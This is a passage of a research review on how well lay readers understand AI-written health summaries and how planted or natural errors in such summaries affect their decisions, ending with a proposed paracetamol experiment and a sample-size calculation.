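The human and AI summaries got similar ratings. No AI version scored significantly higher than the human ones on any quality, and only one scored significantly lower, for how well it supplied background information. But readers of the human summaries answered the multiple-choice questions significantly more accurately than readers of the AI summaries. Recall did not differ significantly. The prompts also made little difference, and the summaries GPT-4 wrote when prompted for simplicity got the lowest ratings for simplicity.

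Many of the responses were of doubtful quality. Guo and colleagues collected 1,750, dropped 404 incomplete ones and based the main comparison on the other 1,346. For some further analyses they also removed responses that failed an attention question or took an unusually short or long time, which left 459, about a quarter of the total. The timing rule kept only the middle half of the responses, so it removed many careful ones. Still, judging by these counts, about a third of the responses with ordinary timing failed a question that asked only what the text was about.

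Careless answers are usually more likely to hide a difference than create one, and Guo and colleagues found similar patterns in the smaller set, so inattention probably does not explain the advantage of the human summaries. The study's design gives more reason for doubt. Each participant evaluated only one version, so if the same people read all the human summaries, there were only about 21 of them, and a few unusually good readers could have raised the score. Another AI model, LLaMA-3, wrote the questions, and the researchers reviewed them but do not specify whether it worked from the abstracts or the human summaries. Questions based on the human summaries would favour those summaries, because an AI version could omit the answer while reporting something equally important.

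### Better understanding after a conversation with a chatbot

Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RELAY*, got the opposite result. Fifty people without medical training first read three summaries by experts at Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. For each of three other Cochrane reviews, they asked a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 at least three questions about the abstract, then read an AI summary tailored to the conversation. They averaged 9.83 out of 12 on comprehension with the personalised summaries and 9.03 with the expert ones.

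The difference of 0.80 points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.21 to 1.39. Of the 50 readers, 27 scored higher with the personalised summaries, 13 scored lower and 10 scored the same. Ten readers got full marks with the personalised summaries, so a harder test might have shown a larger gain.

Readers also rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine qualities, especially for explaining unfamiliar ideas, but the ratings had almost no correlation with comprehension (.08 at most, where 1 is a perfect match). In the study by Guo and colleagues, ratings weakly predicted comprehension. In the smaller set of responses, a rating one standard deviation higher went with about four percentage points more accuracy, or roughly one extra correct answer for every eight readers. A rating may therefore be a weak sign of whether one reader understood, but average ratings still don't show which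 of two texts people understand better.

Readers' opinions of their own expertise were also a poor guide to how well they answered. Of those who called themselves experts on a topic, 21 per cent answered all three questions correctly, compared with 53 per cent of those who had never encountered it. The self-described experts also tended to spend less time on the task.

The main weakness of the study by Chan and colleagues is that everyone read the expert summaries first. The researchers chose this order because questioning a chatbot might teach skills that would help with a later text. But it means that practice with the test could have raised the scores for the personalised summaries. Scores jumped when the chatbot was introduced and did not climb steadily before or after, so gradual practice is a less likely explanation, though still possible. Of the 83 people who completed the first stage,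 50 finished the study, and those who stayed may have been keener on chatbots than those who left.

### Personalised summaries contained more unsupported claims

In a separate experiment, Chan and colleagues had five models write summaries with and without information about the reader. GPT-5.2 then gave each claim 1 point if the evidence fully supported it, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. For faithfulness, it compared claims that restated the abstract with the abstract itself. For factuality, it compared added explanations with passages from PubMed, a database of medical research. These are the average scores for summaries that GPT-5.2 wrote:

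| Information about the reader | Faithfulness | Factuality of added explanations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.976 | 0.642 |
| Survey answers | 0.952 | 0.509 |
| Survey answers retold as a life story | 0.923 | 0.488 |

Both scores also fell for the other four models. Using the survey answers lowered GPT-5.2's faithfulness score by only 0.024, but this doubled its shortfall from a perfect score, from 0.024 to 0.048.

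A factuality score of 0.509 does not mean that half of the explanations were false, because the checker compared each claim with only five passages, and a true explanation could score nothing if none of them mentioned it. Personalised explanations may also use everyday examples that seldom appear in research papers. The checker seems fairly reliable, since its verdicts matched those of the majority of three medical annotators on 90.9 per cent of 77 claims.

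The models personalised these summaries using surveys or earlier reading rather than a conversation about the same abstract, and the 50 readers did not see them. The experiment therefore shows a risk of personalisation, but it does not measure how many errors the readers saw or whether those errors misled them.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies differ too much to serve as a direct test of whether people or AI models write better summaries.

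| | Guo and colleagues | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 for the chatbot |
| Before the AI summary | No conversation | At least three questions to a chatbot |
| Human summaries | From a range of journals | From Cochrane |
| Shorter text | Human | AI |
| Topics of the questions | Purpose, methods, results | Purpose, results |
| Better understood | Human | AI |

The newer model may write better, but neither study tested both generations on the same readers. The conversation is at least as good an explanation, because people discussed the review with the chatbot before reading the personalised summary, whereas they read the expert summary without that help. Longer conversations did not produce larger gains, but since everyone had to ask questions, this does not show how much people would have learned from the personalised summary alone.

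Length may also have mattered, since readers in both studies did better with the shorter text. In the first study, the human summaries were the shortest. In the second, the AI summaries averaged 285 words and the Cochrane summaries 398.

A Croatian trial, *No overall differences in breast cancer patients’ perception and comprehension* (2026), comes closer to testing the text itself. Researchers randomly gave 133 patients either Cochrane's own summaries of research on exercise and psychological support or versions by ChatGPT-4o, without telling them which. Comprehension did not differ significantly overall, and a later analysis supported treating the two as equivalent, although the effect varied by topic.

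If an ordinary AI summary is about as easy to understand as a Cochrane one, the gain that Chan and colleagues found probably came from the conversation, the tailoring, the order of the test or the newer model. Researchers could separate these causes by giving some readers the AI summary without a conversation and others the conversation followed by the expert summary.

### Discharge letters and other patient records

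AI summaries have an easier comparison in hospitals, where the alternative is often a letter from one doctor to another. *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients' Medical Comprehension* (Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues, 2026) tested letters about high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes and diabetic kidney disease on 48 people in Germany who were trained to act as patients. Each person read a hospital discharge letter and GPT-4's plain-language version of it, in random order, and answered open questions after each one with the letter still available.

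For each case, physicians had listed 24 points that a patient needed to know to stay safe. Two clinicians judged whether the readers had reported each point fully, partly or not at all. The table shows the share of points that readers reported fully. The row for complications is calculated from the study's other counts.

| Topic | Hospital letter | GPT-4 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | 50.8% | 66.9% |
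| Appointments and other follow-up | 39.2% | 49.4% |
| Preventing complications | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| Lifestyle and managing the disease | 39.7% | 42.6% |
| All topics | 38.5% | 45.7% |

Readers failed to report 24.3 per cent of the points with the GPT-4 letters, compared with 34.8 per cent with the hospital letters. The points they still missed most often included several that link a symptom to an action, such as how to recognise and respond to low blood sugar. A patient who misses one of these may wait at home when they need treatment.

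GPT-4 had left out five of the 72 safety points altogether, and the main analysis excluded them for both letters. Holderried and colleagues report that including them did not change the overall pattern, but it probably made the benefit smaller. Suppose that readers of the hospital letters missed these five points as often as the others, and that no reader of the GPT-4 letters could report them:

> Points missed with the GPT-4 letter = (67 × 24.3% + 5 × 100%) / 72 = 29.6%

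The advantage of GPT-4's letters over the hospital letters would shrink from 10.5 percentage points to about five. GPT-4's letters would still be better on average, but a patient who needed one of the missing points would be better off with the hospital letter.

The research team had checked the GPT-4 letters for accuracy and completeness in an earlier study, but the letters still had the gaps when the actors read them. The actors also differed from ordinary patients. None was reading about their own illness, and 24 of the 38 whose education was known had a university degree. Holderried and colleagues expect real patients to understand less of either letter.

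*Large language models (LLMs) substantially improved patient comprehension of discharge summaries* (Cheng, 2026) describes a study by Kumar and colleagues in which an AI model translated clinical notes into plain language. Comprehension improved on both patients' own ratings and an objective measure, especially among patients with limited health literacy.

*Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes plans for two randomised trials at a neurosurgery clinic in Dresden. One would include about 300 outpatients due to discuss treatment, and the other about 300 inpatients going home after surgery. Half the patients in each trial would receive a plain-language summary of their referral or discharge document before seeing the doctor. A system based on Claude would write each summary, and staff would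 check it against the original before the patient saw it.

The main outcome is how patients rate the conversation with their doctor. Patients also rate their own understanding on a single five-point question, and the researchers do not follow them up after the consultation. The trials can therefore show whether checked summaries improve consultations, but not whether patients understood their diagnosis or took the right medicine afterwards. One researcher is affiliated with the company that built the system.

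The first results appear favourable. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations*, reports that patients who received plain summaries before their consultations described better interactions. The study seems to be the Dresden outpatient trial. Redacción Médica's *¿Merece la pena usar la IA para preparar al paciente* (2026) covers a German study, probably the same one, that found a modest gain in satisfaction and shorter consultations but did not examine effects on health.

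Even a large benefit in Dresden would not carry over directly to search results or chatbots, where nobody checks the answer before the reader sees it. The trial plan does include a useful measure of safety, though, because the researchers record as adverse events both clinically relevant inaccuracies in the summaries and distress that requires unplanned support.

### Formulas and programs in place of readers

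Testing people is slow, so developers often use a readability formula instead. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade needed to read a text:

> Grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The label in Terry Davis and her colleagues' study, "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily", has seven words and nine syllables. The readability formula gives it a grade of 2.3, which suits a child of seven or eight. Yet many of the patients, including some with adequate literacy, failed to count out the day's four tablets. The formula is meant for longer passages, but it wouldn't detect misunderstandings there either. Nor would it detect errors, since changing "two tablets" to "ten tablets" in a summary would leave the grade the same.

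Guo and colleagues found that three readability formulas all scored the AI summaries as easier than the human ones, although readers understood the human ones better. The formulas' scores for the human summaries and the technical abstracts did not differ significantly.

The researchers also tested ten automatic metrics, which are programs that score a text. ROUGE and BLEU, two of the best known, count the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference text. They would give a high score to a summary that changed "unlikely to cause harm" to "likely to cause harm", because almost every word matches.

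Only one of the ten metrics, QAEval, significantly predicted comprehension in the smaller set of 459 responses. Five metrics, including ROUGE, did so in the full set, but none was a strong predictor. A QAEval score one standard deviation higher was associated with about four percentage points more accuracy, which made it no better a predictor than readers' own ratings.

QAEval is a simple simulated reader. One program generates questions from a reference text, and another tries to answer them from the summary. This can reveal missing facts, which may be why QAEval did better than most of the others. But a person might skip the last paragraph or mistake a positive test for good news, and QAEval does not simulate those errors. Language models that simulate patients seeking advice on where to go for care are more elaborate, and researchers need to check them against real people too.

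### When readers understand a mistake perfectly

Better comprehension helps readers only if the text is correct. Suppose a dense but correct page gives the daily limit for paracetamol as eight 500 mg tablets, and 60 of 100 readers take this in. A clearer AI summary wrongly gives the tablet size as 1 g, and 90 of 100 readers take that in. On a test of what each text says, comprehension rises from 60 to 90 per cent, but the number of readers who know the safe limit falls from 60 to at most 10.

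A clear summary can still be better on average than the dense page if such errors are rare. If 5 per cent of summaries got the limit wrong and 90 per cent of readers understood whatever they read, about 86 in 100 would learn the right limit and between four and five would learn a wrong one. Sixty in 100 would learn the right limit from the dense page, though some of the other 40 would know they were confused and ask a pharmacist.

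The discharge letter study suggests that this risk is greatest for information about medication. The GPT-4 letters improved understanding of medication more than of any other topic, so more readers would probably take in a wrong dose from one of these letters than from a hospital letter. In the Munich trial of AI-simplified CT reports, the simplified reports were easier for patients to read, but the model had also introduced clinically relevant errors, according to The ASCO Post.

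Explanations carry a similar risk. Guo and colleagues found that readers who thought a summary gave them the background they needed tended to score higher on comprehension. But Chan and colleagues found less support for added explanations than for any other kind of claim, and personalisation lowered that support further.

Chan and colleagues also looked at the conversations of the five readers whose scores fell by more than one point after using the chatbot. One had read about programmes to improve children's diet and exercise in childcare. The review had found that these had little or no effect, but the chatbot described what such programmes often include, and the reader then chose answers that contradicted the review's conclusions. Another reader asked about two cough medicines, and the chatbot emphasised that they were recommended for children over two. When asked which age group raised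 safety concerns, the reader chose the older children instead of those under two. These five readers had scored unusually well on the expert summaries, so chance could explain part of the decline, but their wrong answers closely match what the chatbot had emphasised.

How researchers mark a test determines whether it can detect this kind of harm. If they mark answers against the summary, a reader who repeats a wrong dose from it gets full marks. Marking against the source catches that error, but also penalizes readers who misread a correct summary. Holderried and colleagues made the better choice by taking their safety points from the original letters, but their main analysis excluded the points that GPT-4 had omitted. To distinguish a misleading summary from a misread one, researchers need to compare each answer with both the summary and the correct medical advice, and count a missing warning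 as a failure of the summary.

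## Experiments that show readers a wrong answer

Comprehension tests measure what readers understand from a text, but a reader can absorb an error without acting on it. To test whether an error changes decisions, researchers deliberately add one to a text. Ideally, they write two versions that differ only in the error, randomly assign each reader to one, and compare the two groups' choices.

An audit cannot establish that faulty summaries cause harmful choices, even if the auditor also knows what readers did afterwards. Suppose people who read faulty AI Overviews make more harmful choices than people who read accurate ones. Google may have shown the faulty ones for harder questions, or to people who were already more ill or more confused. Randomly assigning readers to a faulty or correct version spreads such differences evenly across the groups, apart from chance. If 40 of 100 readers of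 the faulty version then make a harmful choice, compared with 30 of 100 readers of the correct one, the error caused about ten extra harmful choices per 100 readers. Researchers still need audits to measure how often real summaries contain the error.

### Search results that favour the wrong answer

The method is older than AI Overviews. In *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions*, Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017) asked 60 university students to decide whether each of ten medical treatments helps, does not help, or has inconclusive evidence behind it. The researchers chose five treatments that help and five that do not, and took the right answers from Cochrane reviews.

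Each student judged two treatments unaided. For the other eight, they saw a page of ten search results that they could open and read. On half of these pages, eight results were correct and two incorrect, and on the other half the proportions were reversed. The table shows the rounded outcomes per 100 decisions.

| Decision | No search | Mostly incorrect results | Mostly correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
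| Right | 43 | 23 | 65 |
| Opposite of the truth | 20 | 38 | 10 |
| "Inconclusive" | 37 | 39 | 26 |

When most of the results were incorrect, students gave fewer right answers and more answers that were the opposite of the truth, by almost the same amount. The share of undecided answers hardly changed, so the bad results misled students rather than just confusing them. The students did worse than with no search at all, even though every page included two correct results, one of them in the top three.

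Pogacar and colleagues call a decision harmful if it is the opposite of the truth. This measures wrong beliefs, which vary greatly in how much injury they are likely to cause. Someone who wrongly thinks that insoles cure back pain loses a little money, while someone who wrongly thinks that benzodiazepines do not help with alcohol withdrawal could refuse a treatment they need.

The effect also varied by treatment. Half of the students who judged unaided knew that cinnamon does not help diabetes, but none of those who saw mostly incorrect results gave that answer. For caffeine and asthma, mostly incorrect results seemed to help, since right answers rose from 8 to 25 per cent. Almost everyone had started with the wrong belief, so the two correct pages may have outweighed the eight others. Only 12 students judged each treatment unaided, so chance could explain much of this variation.

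Prior knowledge gave some protection. Students who knew a treatment well were right 34 per cent of the time when shown mostly incorrect results, compared with 20 per cent for other students.

Eight wrong results out of ten may be realistic for a treatment that does not work. Pogacar and colleagues cite an earlier study of a major search engine in which about 81 per cent of the top ten results for such questions described the treatment as helpful. An AI Overview poses a different problem, because a single wrong answer can appear above links to pages that are right.

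### An AI Overview made to answer wrongly

In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) tested that arrangement with three of the same questions: whether antioxidants help female infertility, whether melatonin helps jet lag, and whether traction (mechanical stretching of the spine) helps low back pain. Of the three treatments, only melatonin works. The researchers recruited 261 people online, gave each person one question, and let them search freely before answering yes or no.

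One group saw only ordinary search links. A second group also saw an AI Overview written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, which the researchers instructed to give the wrong answer whenever someone searched for the treatment question directly. The third group had the same Overview and a chatbot that coached them in checking sources but did not answer the treatment question.

| | Links only | Wrong Overview | Wrong Overview and coach |
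|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 88 | 81 | 92 |
| Answered correctly | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Opened at least one search result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |

The wrong Overview lowered the share of correct answers by 22.7 percentage points compared with links alone. Confidence did not differ significantly between the groups, and readers who feel sure of a wrong answer have little reason to check it with a pharmacist.

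The coach's effect is uncertain. Its group differed from the links group by almost 14 points. The difference was not statistically significant, but only because Bink and colleagues had set a strict threshold to allow for testing four hypotheses (the p-value was .043 and the threshold .0125). A gap that large is poor evidence that coaching undid the damage. Participants chatted with the coach for about three minutes on average, usually before they searched, and fewer than half went on to open a result.

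The error probably did not mislead people equally on all three questions. Across all groups, 89.4 per cent of the 85 people asked about melatonin answered correctly, so only nine were wrong. If the questions were spread evenly over the groups, about 56 of the 85 were assigned the wrong Overview, and at least five in six of those 56 would still have answered correctly. Most of the error's effect therefore came from the questions on antioxidants and traction, where the false answer was that a useless treatment works. People may believe good news about a treatment more readily than bad news, a bias that Pogacar and colleagues also found. Participants may also have known more about melatonin.

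No group was given a correct Overview, so the 22.7-point loss is hard to interpret. Some of it may come from having any answer at the top of the page, which could discourage people from opening the links. But a correct Overview might have raised the score well above 65.9 per cent, in which case the gap between a wrong Overview and a correct one would be larger than 22.7 points.

An experiment on a different subject shows how much the missing group can matter. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), Møller, Bassignana and colleagues asked 917 people questions about short YouTube videos on topics such as the 2025 Louvre robbery. Some had no AI assistant, some had an accurate one, and some had one that was accurate for two rounds and then gave false answers in the third.

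Among people who had not watched the relevant part of the video, the accurate assistant raised the share of correct answers by 27 to 35 points compared with no assistant, and the false one lowered it by 29 to 32. The difference between getting a right and a wrong AI answer was therefore about twice the difference between getting either one and having no assistant. Among people who had watched the relevant part, the false answers lowered the share by only 5 to 9 points. Participants chose whether to watch, so the smaller drop may partly reflect differences between those who watched and those who didn't.

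The two accurate rounds also make this design more realistic for health summaries, because most people will see a run of good answers before their first serious error. Participants in the experiment by Bink and colleagues answered only one question, so they had no time to build up trust.

### Summaries that leave out one side

A summary can mislead readers without reversing what its sources say. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about one of four health topics: raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Four of the 12 results on each page described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral.

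Four fifths of the participants also saw a 100-word AI summary of the page. The researchers had told GPT-4o to cover only the benefits or only the harms, and to add nothing that was not on the page. In the terms used here, they planted an omission, though some participants' material also contained factual errors, which the researchers corrected afterwards.

Participants then rated their attitude to the product or practice on a six-point scale. Compared with people who saw no summary, those whose summary covered only benefits were 0.38 points more favourable, and those whose summary covered only harms were 0.40 points less favourable. Everyone had the same 12 results, and people with a summary spent no longer on the page than people without one. The results included the information each summary left out, but enough readers relied on the summary to shift the average.

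The effect on people's intentions was less consistent. The summary of harms lowered their stated likelihood of consuming the product, or taking a similar action, by 0.35 points. The summary of benefits raised it by 0.15 points, which was not statistically significant. The two shifts did not differ significantly in size, so these results do not show that one-sided summaries of harms persuade people more than one-sided summaries of benefits.

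These effects are small. Intentions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which would typically change a choice made by 30 per cent of people by seven or eight percentage points. Summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the topic, who are also the people most likely to need a summary.

Xu and colleagues did not include a balanced AI summary either, so they cannot separate the effect of the omission from the effect of reading any summary. Participants also could not click on the results, and the websites had invented names. On a real page, some readers would recognise a health agency and trust it over the summary.

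### Whether readers notice a poor answer

Readers might avoid harm by recognising a bad answer. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested this with mistakes that a model had made by itself. They had GPT-3 answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, with "yes", "maybe" or "no". An answer counted as low in accuracy if most of the verdicts were "maybe" or "no", and 44 per cent of the answers fell into this group.

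In one experiment, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them. They imagined that they were the patient who had asked.

| Average rating | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Lay readers rated the low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. Their stated willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between the three kinds of answer, so it did not clearly reflect the physicians' doubts about an answer. In a separate experiment, people could tell AI answers from doctors' answers no better than chance.

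The study appeared in *NEJM AI*. MIT Media Lab's summary of the published version, *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, calls the low-accuracy advice "potentially harmful". But the physicians rated accuracy, not harm, and an answer with three ratings of "maybe" and one of "yes" counted as low-accuracy, so some of these answers may have been vague rather than dangerous.

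The doctors' answers were also only a modest standard for comparison. Six other physicians rated the doctors' and AI answers without knowing which were which, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Shekar and colleagues did not write correct and incorrect versions of the same answer, so the answers differed in many ways besides accuracy. The study also used GPT-3, which is far weaker than current models.

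In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) found that readers were more alert to wrong answers. They showed 115 people 15 short chatbot conversations about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn, and a child with a high fever. Five of the answers were inaccurate, mostly because they wrongly reassured the user. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their trust in these answers about two points lower than in the accurate ones.

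People accepted some wrong answers more often than others. Only 11 per cent accepted a reply telling the user to ignore heartburn because it is never dangerous, but 36 per cent accepted one that attributed the headache to eye strain or dehydration. The second mistake is easier to believe because eye strain does cause headaches, but disturbed vision can be a sign of something serious. Researchers who test only absurd errors will probably overestimate how well readers spot mistakes in ordinary use.

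The task was also easier because everyone saw the conversations in the same order, with each inaccurate answer straight after an accurate one about the same problem. A participant who had just read that chest pain could be a heart attack had reason to doubt the next reply. People who ask a chatbot about their own chest pain do not have a correct answer to compare. The researchers also decided which answers were accurate without asking a clinician to check, and they did not assign the answers at random.

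### Links that raise trust

In the experiment by Bink and colleagues, more than a third of the people assigned the wrong Overview opened none of the search results. Readers who do not open a link may still take its presence as a sign of quality. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this on a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. They took real AI Overviews on nine questions and randomly showed them with or without links. Some links were valid, while others were invented, did not work or led to the wrong place.

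Participants rated each answer on five statements, such as whether it was accurate and complete. Adding links raised their trust and their willingness to share the answer with a friend, and it made no difference whether the links were valid. The text of the answers stayed the same, so the experiment changed their sourcing but not their accuracy. It shows that invalid links can make a text seem more credible, but not that readers made worse decisions as a result.

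The evidence is weaker for health. Two of the nine questions were about health, one on how often adults need vaccines and one on whether universal healthcare benefits citizens' health. Links did not significantly raise trust for either. An effect could have gone undetected, because a single question provides much less data than all nine together, but the overall result should not be quoted as a finding about medical answers.

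Marking the AI's low-confidence phrases reduced trust on both health questions. This is useful only if the marked phrases are wrong, since marking correct ones may put readers off good advice.

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of 18 studies of AI advice, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) conclude that source citations are among the more reliable ways to make people depend less on wrong answers. This seems to contradict the finding on links, but both can be true because trusting a text and using its advice are different outcomes. A reader who follows a working link may discover the error, while a reader who never clicks, or whose link is broken, may be reassured without having checked the source.

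Which effect is stronger for health summaries therefore depends on how many people click and what they find. In the September 2026 audit of AI Overviews, the cited pages did not support roughly 43 per cent of the statements that had a checkable link, so the link often gave readers no good reason to trust the statement.

All 18 studies examined whether people relied on the AI, but only six examined whether people verified its answers, and only two examined whether people doubted them. Blanchard and colleagues also found that general warnings, such as a note that the AI can make mistakes, had weak and mixed effects. Adding an explanation to an answer can make people rely on the answer more, whether it is right or wrong.

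### Which errors researchers have planted

Most of these experiments reversed an answer or gave one that was plainly wrong. Yes-or-no questions are convenient because a Cochrane review supplies the right answer and a computer can mark the response. Two other kinds of planted error, invented science and overstated certainty, are closer to what a summary might contain. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants read an AI conversation about exercise and mental health that included invented science, such as "stress toxins" stored in the muscles. Boutron and colleagues gave patients health news stories that overstated certainty, although the stories also contained other kinds of spin.

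The table matches the experiments on lay readers to the seven kinds of error.

| Planted error | Experiment | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Pogacar and colleagues; Bink and colleagues | Participants judged whether a treatment works, and took no action |
| Omission | Xu and colleagues | No balanced summary for comparison |
| Added claim | *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* | Fanciful claims, unlike a typical AI addition |
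| Overstated certainty | Boutron and colleagues | Several changes at once, in human writing |
| Changed urgency | Denecke and Gabarron | No random assignment |
| Changed number or unit | None | – |
| Lost condition | None on its own | – |

The two gaps matter because changing a number or leaving out a condition can lead directly to an overdose. Some of the exaggerated news stories did leave out a condition, but the effect of that omission cannot be separated from the effect of the other spin.

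Omissions also deserve more than one experiment, since they made up most of the severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark. The caveat trial by Schwartz and Woloshin is still the cleanest test of leaving out a single warning, but it did not use AI-written text.

According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians in one experiment caught between a quarter and a third of planted omissions, about the same share as for factual errors. In another study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found about half of the omissions. Lay readers know less medicine and seldom have the source open, so they would probably notice fewer. It is unknown how many would then make a harmful choice, because an omission they miss may have no bearing on their decision.

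### An experiment to compare the errors

Researchers could fill these gaps with a single experiment. They would write a correct summary of one source text, make several copies with one error each, and randomly assign each participant to one version. Trials in which people consult an unaltered chatbot are closer to real use, but the chatbot's answers vary from person to person, so these trials cannot isolate the effect of one kind of error.

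The paracetamol advice used earlier to illustrate the seven errors would be a suitable source for six of them, because those six can change what a reader does. The seventh, overstated certainty, needs a different source, such as a report of a drug trial, because few people would take a different number of tablets after reading "cannot cause harm" instead of "unlikely to cause harm".

All participants would make the same five decisions, each about a different adult. The correct choice must be clear from the original advice or from basic medicine safety, and pharmacists should agree on it before the experiment starts.

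| Situation | Harmful choice | Errors that could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| A 70 kg neighbour has 1 g tablets and asks for the daily maximum | More than four | Changed number |
| An aunt weighs 43 kg and has a headache | Eight 500 mg tablets a day without asking a pharmacist | Lost condition |
| A friend has liver disease | Eight 500 mg tablets a day without asking a pharmacist | Lost condition, contradiction |
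| A brother already takes eight tablets a day and wants a cold and flu remedy too | Taking both without checking the ingredients | Added claim |
| A cousin has taken 14 tablets today and feels well | Waiting for symptoms | Omission, changed urgency |

Two of these situations allow a direct comparison between missing and false information. The cousin's overdose would test whether leaving out advice about overdoses is as dangerous as advising people to wait until they feel ill. The friend with liver disease would test whether leaving out the warning about that condition is as dangerous as denying the risk. Omissions are less dangerous than false statements if readers respond to missing advice by asking someone, but the two could be equally bad if readers assume there is nothing to worry about.

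The experiment needs two comparison groups. One would read the correct summary, to measure how many people choose badly even when the text is right. The effect of each error is the difference between this group and the group that read the summary containing that error. The other comparison group would read the original page, as the baseline.

All the summaries should be the same length, so when the researchers remove a warning, they should add a harmless sentence in its place. Each summary should have a working link to its source, and the researchers should record who opens it. This would provide evidence on whether readers check sources, which Blanchard and colleagues found to be scarce.

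### How many people the experiment needs

Suppose 30 per cent of people make the harmful choice after reading the correct summary and 40 per cent after reading the faulty one. This 10-point difference is realistic. It is slightly larger than the shift in intentions that Xu and colleagues found, and smaller than the rise from 20 to 38 per cent that Pogacar and colleagues found with mostly incorrect search results.

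Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of reporting an effect that does not exist, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one, known as 80 per cent power. These two conventions correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula. If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, the number of people needed in each group is:

> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²
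>
> n = 7.84 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.60) / 0.10²
>
> n = 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01 = 353

Six error groups and two comparison groups of 353 people each require 2,824 people in total. Testing six errors also raises the risk of a false positive. Correcting for this with a stricter threshold raises the number to about 545 per group, or 4,360 in all, which is still fewer than the 4,927 people in Li and Aral's experiment. Cost is not a serious obstacle either, since Xu and colleagues paid each participant one dollar for about four and a half minutes.

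Researchers would need far more people to detect smaller effects. A rise from 30 to 35 per cent would require about 1,370 per group. Comparing two errors would take similar numbers. If 40 per cent of readers chose badly after one error and 45 per cent after the other, researchers would need about 1,530 readers for each error to detect the difference. With 353 per group, they could therefore identify dangerous errors, but could rank them only if the differences were large. With 90 per group, roughly the size used by Bink and colleagues, researchers can reliably detect only a rise from 30 to about 50 per cent. If they found no effect, the error could still be fairly serious.

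A result from one text about paracetamol might not hold for other medicines. Boutron and colleagues handled a similar problem by using ten news stories in each of their trials. People who read the same story tend to give similar answers, so the researchers enlarged each trial by about a tenth to compensate. Repeating the paracetamol experiment with several sources would need a similar increase in participants.

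The choices would still be hypothetical. Asking people to count out the tablets, as Terry Davis and her colleagues did with sweets, would at least test what they do and not just what they think. Only a field trial could show what people do with their own medicine, and no ethics committee should let researchers deliberately show participants a wrong dose in such a trial.

### Correcting participants afterwards

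An experiment that shows people a medical error leaves some of them believing it unless the researchers correct it. Pogacar and colleagues told every student the truth about all ten treatments at the end. The participants who read about stress toxins learned which claims were false and why. Møller and colleagues told people that the AI might have deceived them, which is reasonable for questions about the Louvre. A general notice is too weak for a medicine, because a reader who has seen "eight 1 g tablets" needs to know that this number was false and the limit is four.

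The correction should come straight after the last decision, before any questions about age or education, because people drop out of online studies. Li and Aral lost 2.6 per cent of their participants after assigning them to groups. At that rate, a study of 4,360 people would lose about 114, including about 86 from groups with a planted error. Researchers should therefore send the correct advice to everyone through the recruitment website, including those who left early. They should also ask the key question again after the correction, and explain the correct answer again to anyone who still gets it wrong.

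Changing the drug's name would reduce the risk further. Boutron and colleagues replaced the names of the treatments in their news stories so that readers could not ask for them. But people have bought paracetamol for years, and some know the dose limit well enough to reject a wrong one. Nobody would know the limit for an invented drug, so the experiment would exaggerate the harm the same error does to people reading about a medicine they already use.

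## Trials of lay people choosing care with a chatbot's help

People who consult a chatbot about their symptoms partly determine the answer by what they type, whereas researchers who plant an error decide what every reader sees. To study this exchange, researchers give lay people a medical scenario and an unaltered chatbot, then record what care they choose. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, run with 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024.

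### Ten scenarios and three chatbots

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a blood clot in the lungs, and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Each scenario also included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered.

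The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the NHS's. Each participant chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered for one or two scenarios, until every group had given 600 responses. A response counted as naming a relevant condition if it included at least one from the doctors' list. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. Heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* is the source for the control group's percentages.

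| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right disposition |
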